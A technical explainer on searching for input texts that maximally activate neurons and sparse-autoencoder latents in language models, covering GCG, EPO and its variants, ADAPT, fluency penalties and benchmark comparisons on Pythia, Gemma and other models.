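$$f = x_1 x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_1} = x_2, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_2} = x_1$$

Each gradient equals the value of the other variable, so the estimate for one token depends on whether the other is already there:

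| Current text | Activation | Estimated gain from "for" | Estimated gain from "example" |
|---|---|---|---|
| red car | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| for car | 0 | already present | 1 |
| red example | 0 | 1 | already present |

Starting from "for car" or "red example", the estimate identifies the missing token and predicts the gain exactly. Starting from "red car", both gradients are zero, so every token gets the same estimate. A better estimate of single swaps would not help, because no single swap changes the activation. Changing both tokens to get "for example" raises the activation by 1, and all of that gain comes from the product of the two changes, which a first-order estimate omits.

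The search then has nothing to guide it. If it breaks ties at random, it has about a 1 in 50,000 chance per round of moving to a text with "for" or "example" in the right place. Even from "for car", it can take many rounds to reach "for example". With a shortlist of 512 tokens per position, a given candidate has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being "for example", so 32 candidates include it about 3% of the time. Otherwise, all the candidates have an activation of zero, and the search may continue from one that no longer contains "for". With a shortlist of 32 tokens, the chance of including "for example" rises to about 40% per round, which fits the observation that a small *k* speeds up convergence.

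Real neurons are rarely this strict. The neuron that Thompson and colleagues studied in most detail, neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B, responds to "example" without "for", so a search can find one part of the phrase and then add the other. But the problem does occur in practice. In *ContextBench*, Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) found that GCG and EPO sometimes recovered a one-token key phrase that a model had learned to react to, but never a phrase of two or three tokens.

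Thompson and colleagues noticed a related problem with two-token words. Replacing only one of the tokens usually turns the word into nonsense and may not raise the activation, even if a different whole word would improve the text. They suggest letting the search insert and delete tokens. They also mention an earlier proposal to average the gradient over several neighbouring texts. In the two-token example, averaging would help only if one of the neighbours contained "for" or "example" in the right place.

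### When a latent is off

A gradient can also be zero because of the function that produces the activation. Many SAE latents use a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If *z* is the weighted sum that goes into the ReLU, then

$$a = \max(0, z), \qquad \frac{\partial a}{\partial x_{t,v}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\partial z}{\partial x_{t,v}} & \text{if } z > 0 \\[6pt] 0 & \text{if } z < 0 \end{cases}$$

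While *z* is negative, the latent is off and all the estimates are zero. A swap that raises *z* from −3 to −1 brings the latent closer to turning on, but the activation is zero before and after, so the search doesn't favour it. This is a serious problem for SAE latents because training keeps most of them off on most text, so a random starting text will often leave the target latent off.

Unlike in the two-token example, the model contains the missing information, because *z* usually has a useful gradient even when it is negative. A search can therefore maximise *z* instead of *a*. Shabalin, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Evolutionary prompt optimization for SAE feature visualization*, used two measures that have this effect. When they maximised two latents at once, they added a constant before the ReLU so that negative values would still receive a gradient. With a constant of 5, for example,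 a latent at −3 counts as 2, and a swap that takes it to −1 raises the count to 4.

They also scored latents by the dot product of the residual stream with the latent's direction, leaving out the SAE's bias and scaling. They said this was to put all latents on the same scale, but a dot product also has a gradient everywhere. They note that the scores are not comparable with ordinary activations. A high score does not guarantee that the latent is active, so anyone using this method should also run the finished text through the SAE.

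The same problem occurs in image models. *Leaky ReLUs That Differ in Forward and Backward Pass Facilitate Activation Maximization* (2024) notes that a leaky ReLU, which keeps a small slope below zero, makes zero gradients less common but does not remove all the difficulties of activation maximisation.

Many language models use the GELU, a smoother function than the ReLU that dips slightly below zero before it rises. Its gradient can be even less helpful than a ReLU's. When *z* is below about −0.75, the slope is negative, so lowering *z* raises the activation slightly. The gradient then favours swaps that move *z* away from the range where the neuron responds strongly. The search can still recover if it tests real swaps and one happens to move *z* past the dip.

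### How well the estimate picks out good swaps

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate on 50 SAE latents from Gemma 2 2B, in preparation for their search method, ADAPT. For each latent, they took the two earlier GCG runs that had reached the highest and lowest activations. They tried 128 one-token changes to each text saved from these runs. Half of the new tokens came from a gradient shortlist of 1,024 tokens per position, and the other half came from the model's next-token predictions. They recorded which changes raised the activation and where the gradient had ranked each new token.

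Successful swaps were spread almost evenly over the shortlist, so a token near the bottom was about as likely to help as one near the top. If the estimate were accurate, most of them would have come from the top. The largest gains were more common there, however, and the highest ranks contributed a disproportionate share of the total improvement.

Cardoso and colleagues conclude that the estimate has a poor signal-to-noise ratio. That fairly describes the order within the shortlist, but the shortlist covers only about 0.4% of Gemma's vocabulary of some 256,000 tokens. When they drew tokens at random from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements fell in the better ranks. The gradient is thus more useful for narrowing down the vocabulary than for choosing among the tokens that remain. GCG uses it in much the same way: it draws tokens at random from the shortlist and uses the model's output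 to choose among them.

The gradient estimate had a different weakness with tokens that the model itself had predicted. Many of the swaps that raised the activation were ranked at the top by the gradient, but another cluster was ranked at the very bottom. The tokens in this cluster were mostly punctuation and formatting. Cardoso and colleagues take this as evidence that the estimate systematically undervalues such tokens. Language models often predict punctuation, though, so part of the cluster may exist simply because many of the candidates were punctuation. Either way, a search that relies only on the gradient shortlist would have missed these swaps, so ADAPT draws some of its candidates from the model's predictions.

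### Different runs, different results

Even with a good shortlist, GCG can get stuck at a local maximum, a text that no available swap improves. Cardoso and colleagues measured how much the outcome depends on luck and on the starting text. They chose 50 latents from later layers, giving more weight to those that were difficult for GCG, and ran the search six times on each. Three runs started from a text the model had written, and three from a string of random tokens.

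The three runs from each starting text differed only in their random choices of positions and tokens. The median gap between the best and worst runs was 0.20 of the latent's highest activation in the dataset. For example, if that highest activation is 10, one run might end at 6 and another at 8.

The model-written text led to a higher activation than the random one in 62% of the configurations compared, where 50% would mean no difference. The advantage is modest and may not apply to model-written texts in general, because there was only one text of each kind. Cardoso and colleagues had chosen these two texts for producing the highest and lowest average activations in an earlier benchmark. The 50 latents came from that benchmark too, so some of the advantage could be a repeat of that earlier result.

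They suggest two reasons why latents are hard to maximise. Some latents respond to a single token, which is hard to find in a vocabulary of 256,000. The directions of different latents also overlap, so text that matches one latent can slightly activate another. A search may follow this weak response towards the wrong pattern, especially early on, when the activation is still low.

Thompson and colleagues saw even larger differences on neuron 5 in layer 10 of Pythia-12B. They ran EPO 60 times from different random texts, and the highest activation it found ranged from 2.4 in the worst run to 10.2 in the best. Activations above 5 come almost only from phrases related to examples, but many other texts produce activations up to 5. A single run that reached only 2.4 would probably not have shown that the neuron responds to such phrases. The result of a run is therefore only a lower bound on the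 neuron's maximum activation, and a low value may mean that the search got stuck.

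## Trading activation against readable text

Even a search that doesn't get stuck may end on unreadable text. The highest-activating text that Thompson and colleagues found for neuron 0 in layer 2 of Pythia-12B was "OPLE COURT) st Additional Attours shinelicense Copyright Sent". The neuron's activation on it is 6.71, but a reader cannot tell which part of the string matters or what kind of text the neuron responds to.

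GCG does not penalise such strings, because it keeps whichever swap raises the activation most. Cardoso and colleagues describe its usual output as an incoherent mix of languages, scripts, punctuation and word fragments.

Gibberish may also be poor evidence of how a neuron behaves on ordinary text. In *Unnatural language processing*, Kervadec, Franzon and Baroni (2023) compared prompts written by people with prompts generated by machine. The two kinds produced different activation patterns in the model even when its output was similar. The researchers tentatively suggest that only natural language engages the parts of the model that specialise in language.

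### A penalty on improbable text

The usual remedy is a fluency penalty, which lowers the score of text that is improbable under a language model. Before researchers applied such penalties to neurons, they used them in searches for prompts, with mixed results. In *Toward Human Readable Prompt Tuning* (2022), which searched for prompts that help a model perform a task, the penalty made the prompts more fluent and the model more accurate. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), which searched for substitutes for known prompts, the penalty removed some of the strange tokens, but the substitutes matched the originals less closely.

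EPO subtracts the penalty from the activation. For a text **t** of *n* tokens, the score is

$$L_\lambda(\mathbf{t}) = f(\mathbf{t}) - \lambda\, C(\mathbf{t}), \qquad C(\mathbf{t}) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})$$

Here *f* is the neuron's activation and *p* is the probability of each token given the tokens before it. *C* is the mean cross-entropy per token, which is low for fluent text. For example, three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.01 have cross-entropies of about 0.7, 2.3 and 4.6, so the mean is 2.5. Some papers instead report perplexity, which is *e* raised to the mean cross-entropy. In this example it is about 13, so the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 13 equally likely tokens.

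The weight λ sets how much fluency counts relative to activation. If λ is 2, a swap that raises the cross-entropy by 1 must raise the activation by more than 2 to improve the score. If λ is 0, the penalty disappears, and a search on a single text is the same as GCG.

The model that measures fluency can differ from the model under study, as long as both use the same tokens. Thompson and colleagues used Pythia-12B for both, and found that larger models produced texts that were easier for people to understand but required more compute. Cardoso and colleagues tested whether the fluency penalty also makes SAE latents easier to interpret, and found no clear improvement.

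### What counts as ordinary text

To calibrate the scale, Thompson and colleagues measured the cross-entropy of 12-token passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text that was also Pythia's training data. The mean was 3.7, with a standard deviation of 1.1. Two standard deviations above the mean is 5.9, so they treated any text below 6 as reasonably ordinary. These values are higher than those for long documents because a short passage gives the model little context to predict from.

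The limit of 6 is generous, since it corresponds to a perplexity of about 400, ten times that of an average passage, but very few strings meet it. The probabilities of all 12-token texts add up to one, so at most *e*⁷², or about 2 × 10³¹, of them can have a mean cross-entropy of 6 or less. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, that is fewer than one text in 10²⁵. A search that ignores fluency is therefore very unlikely to end on an ordinary text.

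A low cross-entropy doesn't guarantee that a text makes sense. One of the texts for the layer 2 neuron, "HRC) and other discoursing agencies. In Chap", has a cross-entropy of 4.4, which is within one standard deviation of the average for the Pile. Few people would write this text, even though each token is fairly probable given the ones before it.

### Eight weights in one search

No single value of λ suits every neuron. Some neurons reach an activation of 3 and others 10, so the same penalty can dominate one search and barely affect another. The right value also depends on how strange a text the reader will accept. Thompson and colleagues therefore search with eight values of λ at once, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale: 0.10, 0.19, 0.37, 0.72, 1.39, 2.68, 5.18 and 10.

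EPO starts with a population of eight random texts, each 12 tokens long. In every round it creates 32 one-token variants of each text, as GCG does, except that its gradient estimates use the whole score rather than the activation alone. For each of the eight weights, EPO scores all 256 variants and copies the best one into the next population.

The same child can win under several weights and then fills several places, which is called selection with replacement. Suppose that a round of the search on the traffic-light neuron includes four children with these invented values:

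| Child | Activation | Cross-entropy | Score at λ = 0.10 | Score at λ = 0.72 | Score at λ = 2.68 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the light had turned green | 6.0 | 3.5 | 5.65 | 3.48 | **−3.38** |
| amber light then light green | 9.0 | 6.0 | 8.40 | **4.68** | −7.08 |
| lights amber greenlit green | 9.5 | 8.5 | 8.65 | 3.38 | −13.28 |
| light amber greenlight green | 11.0 | 10.0 | **10.00** | 3.80 | −15.80 |

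If these four beat all the other children, "light amber greenlight green" wins under the three lowest weights, so it takes three places. "Amber light then light green" takes one, and "the light had turned green" takes the remaining four. Thompson and colleagues also tried forcing the population to contain eight different texts, but the results were substantially worse.

"Lights amber greenlit green" is never selected, whatever the weight on cross-entropy, even though no other child is both more fluent and more strongly activating. Compared with "amber light then light green", it gains only 0.5 of activation for 2.5 more cross-entropy, while "light amber greenlight green" gains 2 for 4 more. If the weight is low enough for the first trade to improve the score, the second improves it more. A search that ranks texts by a weighted sum will always pass over some reasonable compromises like this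 one.

EPO still gets stuck often, so it restarts every 30 rounds. It draws a weight at random between 0.667 and 6, keeps the text that scores best under that weight and discards the rest. In the example, it would keep "the light had turned green" in about nine restarts out of ten, because that text scores best at any weight above 1.2. It would never keep "Light amber greenlight green". Restarts therefore tend to return the search to a fairly fluent text, which it then starts improving again. The population is much worse immediately after a restart, but Thompson and colleagues report that ten rounds are usually enough for large improvements at every level of fluency.

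A run tests 76,800 children over 300 rounds. It produces a Pareto frontier, the set of texts for which the search found no alternative that was both more fluent and more strongly activating. The reader can choose a compromise after the search instead of before it. Some published frontiers contain up to 12 texts, more than the population holds, so they must include texts from earlier rounds.

A drawback of this design is that the eight places are not independent searches. Cardoso and colleagues point out that every child competes with every other, so the population soon consists of minor variants of one text. They argue that the same computing time could go into separate searches from different starting texts. Thompson and colleagues left a systematic study of EPO's design for later work, so their paper does not show how much the restarts or the number of weights contribute.

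### Reading one neuron's frontier

The variants on a frontier can be useful because many of them differ in only one or two words. Below is the frontier from one run on neuron 5 in layer 27 of Pythia-12B, with the published perplexities converted to cross-entropies:

| Text | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best. | 3.2 | −0.11 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the best m | 3.4 | 2.27 |
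| wont win it. I think Jace is the best m | 3.6 | 2.66 |
| wont get it. I think Jace is the surprise m | 4.1 | 3.02 |
| wont get taken. I think Jace is the surprise m | 4.6 | 3.30 |
| naive poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 7.1 | 4.52 |
| selection poker is. ALL predict JLO being the first m | 7.4 | 4.59 |

Replacing the final full stop with "m" raises the neuron's activation from −0.11 to 2.27 and makes the text only slightly less probable. Changing "best" to "surprise" in the same sentence adds another 0.75. Changing "get" to "win" near the beginning adds 0.39, so the activation also depends on words well before the end. Each pair of texts differs in only one place and so shows the effect of that change, which unrelated passages from a corpus would not.

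The two strongest texts are close to gibberish, but like all the fluent texts that activate the neuron, they include somebody's opinion about a person and break off at an "m" after "the best", "the surprise" or "the first". The neuron might respond to the start of a word in such a phrase. But the texts in a population all descend from a single text after each restart, so some of the shared words could be inherited from that text and unnecessary for activating the neuron. A second run from a different random start would help to show which words are necessary.

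Thompson and colleagues ran EPO once on each of six neurons, which they did not select for good results. Ordinary text, with a cross-entropy below 6, reached between 59% and 89% of the highest activation found in the same run:

| Neuron | Highest activation below a cross-entropy of 6 | Highest activation overall | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2, neuron 0 | 3.93 | 6.71 | 59% |
| Layer 7, neuron 1 | 2.54 | 3.41 | 74% |
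| Layer 12, neuron 2 | 5.11 | 6.78 | 75% |
| Layer 17, neuron 3 | 3.18 | 3.62 | 88% |
| Layer 22, neuron 4 | 4.84 | 5.41 | 89% |
| Layer 27, neuron 5 | 3.30 | 4.59 | 72% |

The last gains in activation can require a large increase in cross-entropy. For the layer 2 neuron, the strongest text produces only 0.49 more activation than the next strongest, but its cross-entropy is 12.0 compared with 9.2. The strongest text scores higher than the next strongest only at the lowest of the eight weights, 0.10.

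Thompson and colleagues also applied EPO to the model's output, where it is easier to judge whether a text makes sense. They searched for texts that would make a chosen token, such as "dog", the most probable next token. They rejected any text that contained the target word, because otherwise the search often just repeated it. One result for "dog" was "animaux can range from those that can quickly startle your", with a cross-entropy of 4.5. For "grand", the search found "Retail Center, Tradewinds Kona, speaks during its", probably because "grand opening" would fit next. The strongest text for "dog" began with "canine", but the rest was mostly fragments of words and code, and the text's cross-entropy was 9.8. The fluent texts were weaker triggers, but they made it much clearer why the model would predict the word.

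### The "example" neuron

Thompson and colleagues spent the most effort on neuron 5 in layer 10, which responds to "example" and related phrases. Their 60 runs, which would take more than three hours at 200 seconds each, reached peak activations between 2.4 and 10.2. Among texts with a cross-entropy below 5, the highest activation in each run ranged from 0 to 8.6, so some runs found no fluent text that activated the neuron.

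The texts that activated the neuron strongly came in several forms. These are the endings of some of them:

| End of the text | Cross-entropy of the whole text | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| so for example | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| (ie example, if | 3.81 | 6.71 |
| Exsample | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| (For exampl, | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| for EX'd example | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| (so for example | 7.68 | 10.13 |
| example f.ie. | 8.02 | 7.43 |
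| (* ejemplo | 9.66 | 7.64 |

The neuron also responded strongly to "exmaple" and to "example" with a line break in the middle. These consist of different tokens from the correct word, so the neuron must respond to combinations of word pieces and not just to the token for "example". The Spanish word "ejemplo" suggests that it responds to the meaning in more than one language. A reader would have to scan a very large corpus to find "exmaple" among the top examples.

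Other texts combine several phrases, as in "ie for example" and "so for eged example". Thompson and colleagues compare these to adversarial attacks. They suggest that the neuron responds to several phrases separately and that its activation rises when more than one is present. This would be useful evidence about how earlier layers compute the activation, since separate components could detect "i.e." and "example" and add their contributions.

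The published texts support this idea only weakly, because the words before the stacked phrases differ too. "So for example" ends two texts in the table, with activations of 7.34 and 10.13, so the earlier words can change the activation by almost 3. The text with the highest activation, 10.16, ends in plain "example,". A proper test would add and remove "ie" in a fixed sentence and compare the activations.

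The comparison with a corpus is stronger evidence for EPO. Thompson and colleagues scanned 500 million tokens of the Pile and kept the 64 passages that activated the neuron most. At a cross-entropy of about 4, close to the average for ordinary text, EPO's best texts had activations 1 to 1.5 higher than those passages. So EPO's advantage on this neuron did not depend on gibberish, although finding these texts took 60 runs.

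Many unrelated texts produce activations up to 5, so the label "example neuron" describes only the upper part of the neuron's range. EPO is poorly suited to finding what else activates the neuron, because its score favours the strongest trigger at each level of fluency. Starting from different texts gives some variety, since the search gets stuck in different places. Thompson and colleagues would prefer a method that deliberately looks for texts that activate the same neuron through different components of the model. They also suggested using EPO on SAE latents, which Shabalin and colleagues did later in 2024.

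For neuron 1000 in layer 3, even the strongest triggers had no obvious common theme. They included words for components, such as "nodal", "modules" and "subsystem", list numbers such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". The neuron depended mostly on the last few tokens, as is common in early layers, and Thompson and colleagues could not say what it does. EPO still found text that activated the neuron more strongly than the best passage in the dataset, which reached 4.6, so finding text that maximises a neuron's activation does not always make the neuron easier to explain.

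### Random directions and corpus scans

A few neurons cannot show how well EPO works in general, so Thompson and colleagues also tested it on random directions in the residual stream. A random direction probably has no simple meaning, which makes it a test of the search and not of the explanations. They drew 50 directions **v** at each of seven layers, from layer 4 to layer 28, and looked for texts whose residual stream vector **x** aligned with them:

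$$a(\mathbf{t}) = \left(\frac{\mathbf{x}(\mathbf{t}) - \mu}{\sigma}\right) \cdot \mathbf{v}$$

Even after standardising the residual stream with the mean μ and the standard deviation σ, some directions are much easier to align with than others. To make results comparable across directions, the researchers ran 1,024 random strings through the model for each direction and expressed every result in standard deviations above the random strings' mean. If random strings had a mean alignment of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a text with an alignment of 5 would score 6.

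They compared EPO with the best of the random strings and with the best passage from a scan of 100 million tokens of the Pile. Without a limit on cross-entropy, EPO produced the highest alignments. When they counted only EPO texts with a cross-entropy below 6, the corpus scan did slightly better. The random strings fell far short. EPO's alignments were lower in the middle layers than in the early and late ones, but it clearly beat random strings in every layer tested.

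Thompson and colleagues applied the cross-entropy limit of 6 only to EPO. They left the corpus passages unfiltered because they were real text by definition, but a small share of real passages also exceed the limit. If some of the winning passages did, the comparison slightly favoured the scan. The scan also read a fixed amount of text, and a larger corpus would probably contain better passages. The result still shows that much of EPO's advantage on these directions came from text unlike anything in the corpus.

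Giving up some alignment made the texts much more fluent. For each direction, the researchers took the most fluent text whose score was no more than three standard deviations below the best one. These texts had a distribution of cross-entropies much like that of passages from the Pile. This is a large sacrifice, however, since losing three standard deviations would halve a best score of 6.

A later comparison on a larger model separates the effect of the fluency penalty from the effect of the search. In *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, De Schamphelaere, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) took 64 residual stream vectors that Qwen3.6-27B had produced while processing web pages. For each vector, they ran GCG and EPO to find a 32-token text that would produce a vector pointing in the same direction. Their version of EPO used only the three lowest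 of the eight weights, and both methods tested almost the same number of candidates.

| Method | Mean cross-entropy | Cosine similarity to the target |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 13.22 | 0.390 |
| EPO | 4.91 | 0.396 |

The GCG texts were about as improbable as random strings of tokens, while the EPO texts were far more fluent at about the same similarity. The researchers subtracted the average activation before calculating these similarities, but neither search did. On the measure that the searches maximised, GCG scored 0.034 higher, so greater fluency lowered the score only slightly in this test. EPO's fluency penalty didn't always make the texts readable. One text contained the words "In literature. Inherent in the word literature is", and another mixed Spanish and English in "enfocamiento del present and the present tense".

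Both searches did worse than a scan of only 10 million tokens of web text. EPO beat the best passage from the scan for 12% of the targets, and GCG did so for 20%. Thompson and colleagues had found EPO roughly equal to a scan ten times as large on fluent text, but the targets were different. A vector that the model produced while processing a web page is likely to resemble vectors from similar pages, so a scan is more likely to find a close match for it than for a random direction. The mismatch between the two measures of similarity may also have put the searches at a disadvantage.

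Which method is faster depends on the number of targets. In tests by De Schamphelaere and colleagues, EPO took about 930 seconds per target on one graphics card. The corpus scan averaged only 6.3 seconds per target, but that was a single scan covering 512 targets, and it took almost an hour in total. If most of that hour went into running the model over the corpus, which has to happen even for a single target, EPO would be faster for up to three targets and the scan for four or more.

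## Searching for texts that activate sparse-autoencoder latents

A search for text that activates an SAE latent often has no gradient at the start, because the latent is inactive. But its results are easier to judge than those for neurons, because each latent should ideally represent a single pattern. Researchers can also compare the texts it finds with the top dataset examples that Neuronpedia, an online catalogue, lists for many latents.

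Shabalin and colleagues adapted EPO to latents in 2024. Two other groups have since tested searches on larger sets of latents. Graham and colleagues built the benchmark ContextBench, and Cardoso and colleagues designed ADAPT, a search method for latents, and compared it with older methods. The two groups got opposite results on whether EPO or GCG finds higher activations.

### Adapting EPO to latents

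Shabalin and colleagues began with the original EPO code and GPT-2 Small. They picked latent 234 in layer 10 more or less arbitrarily, because its number has three consecutive digits. It seems to activate on text about legalising or decriminalising something. The first run produced a mostly readable text that activated the latent more strongly than any dataset example. But this was easy to achieve because the dataset had only about 3 million tokens, compared with the 500 million that Thompson and colleagues had scanned for their "example" neuron.

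For a second model, the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 1 2B, they rewrote EPO and changed how it creates new texts:

- It draws replacement tokens according to how probable the model finds them after the preceding tokens. A random temperature sets how strongly it favours the likeliest ones.
- In a fifth of cases it ignores the gradient shortlist and relies on the model's predictions alone.
- It always replaces one token, and it also replaces each of the others with a probability of 1.5 divided by the length of the text. In a text of 20 tokens, that adds about 1.4 replacements on average.
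- In a tenth of cases it also moves a random token to another position.

The first two changes steer the search towards fluent text before the fluency penalty applies. The third lets two tokens change together, which may be needed to produce a phrase like "for example", though the search still has to find both correct replacements at the same time.

It is hard to tell how much these changes helped, because the researchers did not compare versions with and without them. They also generated ten times as many candidates as in the original EPO. Each run created 128 variants of each of eight texts in each of 750 rounds, or 768,000 candidates in total.

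An EPO run took about five minutes, compared with less than one for self-explanation, which inserts a latent's direction into the model in place of a token and asks the model what it means. Self-explanation works poorly on small models, which struggle to put the direction into words, whereas EPO only needs the model to process text. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) also explains latents by turning internal representations into words. Shabalin and colleagues recommend EPO for studying a few latents during early experiments, not for cataloguing many.

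They published texts for a selection of Gemma latents and another 400 chosen at random. The selected latents included one for "hmm", one for animal shelters and one that activates on the "and" between antonyms, as in "left and right". They judged that the texts mostly match what they would expect from the dataset examples, but they did not score the match.

### Odd openings, repetition and stray tokens

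Some of the published texts contain material that is due more to the search than to the latent. Gemma gave much of the probability after the start-of-text token to word fragments such as "increa", "secon" and "maneu". The fluency penalty therefore favoured these fragments as openings, and they dominated the first position even when the search did not draw tokens from the model's predictions. The researchers solved this by placing the usual opening of a user's chat message before every text, which gave the model context for predicting the first token.

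Repetition was another problem. For a latent that responds to "quite", some of the strongest texts were little more than the word repeated many times. Shabalin and colleagues showed the most fluent texts for this latent instead, although these had the lowest activations. A fluency penalty only partly prevents repetition because a word becomes easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Graham and colleagues therefore set a lower limit on cross-entropy as well as an upper one.

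The third kind of artefact was harder to spot. One latent responds to a token that occurs several times in a row, yet one of its strongest texts included "shenan", which occurred only once. Some texts for the "hmm" latent contained "unwarran". Shabalin and colleagues suspect that the search picked such tokens because the latent makes the model more likely to predict them next. Their dot-product score may explain this, since it can be high even when the latent is off. Tokens like "shenan" can therefore mislead readers about what activates the latent.

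### Choosing latents for a benchmark

Results on hand-picked latents say little about latents in general, because some are much easier to activate than others. Graham and colleagues selected 102 latents from layer 15 and above of Gemma 2 2B and sorted them by three properties:

| Property | Meaning | Example at one end | Example at the other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density | Share of tokens that activate the latent | Danish text (under 0.1%) | Numerals (over 0.5%) |
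| Vocabulary diversity | Range of words or concepts that activate it | The word "off" | German text |
| Locality | Whether it activates on single tokens or over long passages | A question mark | Fictional text |

The examples are hypothetical. Three levels for each property give 27 combinations, and the benchmark includes at least two latents for each combination. Graham and colleagues left out latents that activate on more than 2% of tokens or fewer than 0.001%. Excluding the rarest latents probably makes the benchmark easier, because a random starting text is least likely to activate them. Graham and colleagues presented a later version of the benchmark at the ICLR 2026 conference. It has 205 latents, including some from Llama-3.1-8B, but its detailed results cover only the original 102.

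### Asking another model to rewrite the text

Graham and colleagues also tested two variants of EPO that use a second model to make the texts more fluent and to help the search escape local maxima. Both start from random web text and run for 150 rounds on 36-token passages.

Every 50 rounds, EPO-Assist gives GPT-4o the current texts in order of activation. It prompts GPT-4o to write grammatical paraphrases of the best texts, along with others that explore different ideas about what the latent responds to. The program trims or pads the new texts to the right length and puts them into the population. GPT-4o does not see the dataset examples or any description of the latent, so it has to infer the pattern from the texts EPO has found.

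EPO-Inpainting uses LLaDA, a diffusion language model that can fill gaps in the middle of a text because it reads the words on both sides. Every 15 rounds, the program keeps the quarter of tokens on which the latent is most active, and each of the others with a probability of 25%. LLaDA rewrites the rest, about 20 of the 36 tokens. This replaces much of the gibberish between the most active tokens, but it could also remove an earlier word that the activation depends on, since that word may not have a high activation itself.

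Neither variant adds much to the running time. On one graphics card, 150 rounds of EPO would take about 160 seconds. LLaDA would add about 5 seconds and GPT-4o about 20.

For comparison, GPT-4o also wrote texts on its own, this time with the dataset examples and Neuronpedia's automatic description of the latent. Graham and colleagues took each method's best text with a cross-entropy between 3 and 9. They divided its activation by the highest activation among the dataset examples:

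| Method | Mean relative activation | Share of latents where it beats EPO | Share where it beats the dataset examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| EPO | 3.11 | n/a | 95.9% |
| EPO-Assist | 3.56 | 57.0% | 94.9% |
| EPO-Inpainting | 3.79 | 60.0% | 96.9% |
| GCG | 2.11 | 6.3% | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o alone | 0.45 | 2.7% | 17.3% |

The three versions of EPO clearly did better than the dataset examples and GPT-4o, but the differences among the three are much smaller. EPO-Inpainting beat EPO on 60% of latents and lost on 37%, and the 95% confidence interval for its win rate runs from 50.5% to 69.6%.

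The mean activations are less reliable than the win rates. The researchers divided each activation by what should be the highest activation among the dataset examples, so no example should score above 1, but one scored 35. For at least some latents, the researchers' measured activations must therefore be inconsistent with the maximum they divided by. The win rates between search methods avoid this problem because, for each latent, both activations are divided by the same number.

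The fluency limits also affect the comparison. A cross-entropy of 9 corresponds to a perplexity of about 8,100, roughly 20 times what Thompson and colleagues' limit of 6 allowed, so some of the qualifying texts may be hard to read. The limits also excluded more than half of GPT-4o's texts, probably because many were too predictable rather than too strange.

Two latents show what the searches can add to dataset examples. The top examples for one suggested that it responds mostly to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants found stronger activations with famous people from the past, who were missing from those examples. Neuronpedia's bad description of the other latent misled GPT-4o, while the EPO searches found that it responds mostly to the number "1".

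The searches improved on the dataset examples most for latents that respond to a diverse vocabulary. This makes sense, because a corpus is likely to contain a strong example for a latent that responds to a single common word, but no corpus covers every combination of words that could activate a latent for a broad subject.

The results so far are for the highest activation at any token in the text. When Graham and colleagues maximised the average over all tokens instead, the methods ranked differently. GCG beat EPO on 68.4% of latents, and EPO-Inpainting only tied with the dataset examples. The researchers considered peak activation the better target, partly because Neuronpedia also selects its examples by peak activation.

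### How ADAPT works

In February 2026, Cardoso and colleagues published ADAPT, which they designed to overcome GCG's noisy gradient estimates and uneven results. It starts from better texts, draws new tokens from two sources and keeps several searches separate.

The starting texts come from a beam search, which extends a set of texts one token at a time and keeps the best after each step. The search needs no gradients, because the model's own predictions supply the new tokens. One run of the model on a text gives both the latent's activation and the predictions for the next token. An earlier method, BEAST, used the same technique to write adversarial prompts.

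A plain beam search does not suit latents well, because Cardoso and colleagues measure the activation at the last token, and each token added to the end moves the point of measurement. If a latent responds only to "foo", the search has to add "foo" at every step to keep the activation high, and it produces "foo foo foo". The words before a single "foo" might matter more, but a search that only adds tokens to the end cannot change them. ADAPT's beam search can therefore insert tokens in the middle of a text as well. It starts with 5,000 one-token texts, which improves the chance that at least one of them activates the latent.

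The main search runs for 25 rounds. In each round, ADAPT creates variants in one of two ways, picked at random with equal probability. One takes tokens from the gradient shortlist, as GCG does. The other takes tokens to which the model assigns a high probability at that position, including punctuation for which the gradient estimate tends to be too low.

ADAPT divides its texts into three groups and, once the beam search starts, keeps them separate. Each group always keeps places for its two best texts. The remaining places go to the variants that improve most on their own group's previous best text. For example, a variant that raises its group's best activation from 3 to 5 takes priority over one that raises another group's from 9 to 9.5. This lets a group that is behind but improving catch up, whereas in EPO it would soon disappear. To prevent one group from taking over, ADAPT limits each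 group to twice its proportional share of the remaining places.

The fluency penalty starts near zero and grows during the search. In round *t*, a text **t** with activation *f*(**t**) and mean cross-entropy *C*(**t**) has the score

$$f(\mathbf{t}) - \lambda_t \max(0,\; C(\mathbf{t}) - \tau), \qquad \lambda_t = \frac{\lambda_{\max}}{1 + e^{-s(t - t_{\mathrm{mid}})}}$$

Texts that meet the fluency threshold τ are exempt from the penalty. The penalty's weight λ rises fastest in round *t*<sub>mid</sub>, and *s* sets how sudden the rise is. The maximum weight in the benchmark was 3. If *s* were 0.5 and *t*<sub>mid</sub> were 15, the weight would be 0.02 in round 5, 1.5 in round 15 and 2.98 in round 25. The search can therefore pass through gibberish at first to reach a high activation, but then has to improve the wording.

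### Testing ADAPT on 486 latents

Cardoso and colleagues compared ADAPT with GCG, BEAST and EPO on 486 latents from Gemma 2 2B, 81 from each of six layers between layer 3 and layer 25. To get a varied sample, they used the same three properties as ContextBench, but calculated them from Neuronpedia's data instead of judging them by hand. To measure locality, for instance, they divided the highest activation in a passage by the sum of all its activations, and averaged the result over several passages. For the sentence "The light turned green again" in the introduction, this gives 6.2 divided by 7.5, or 0.83. A value near 1 means nearly all the activation falls on one token.

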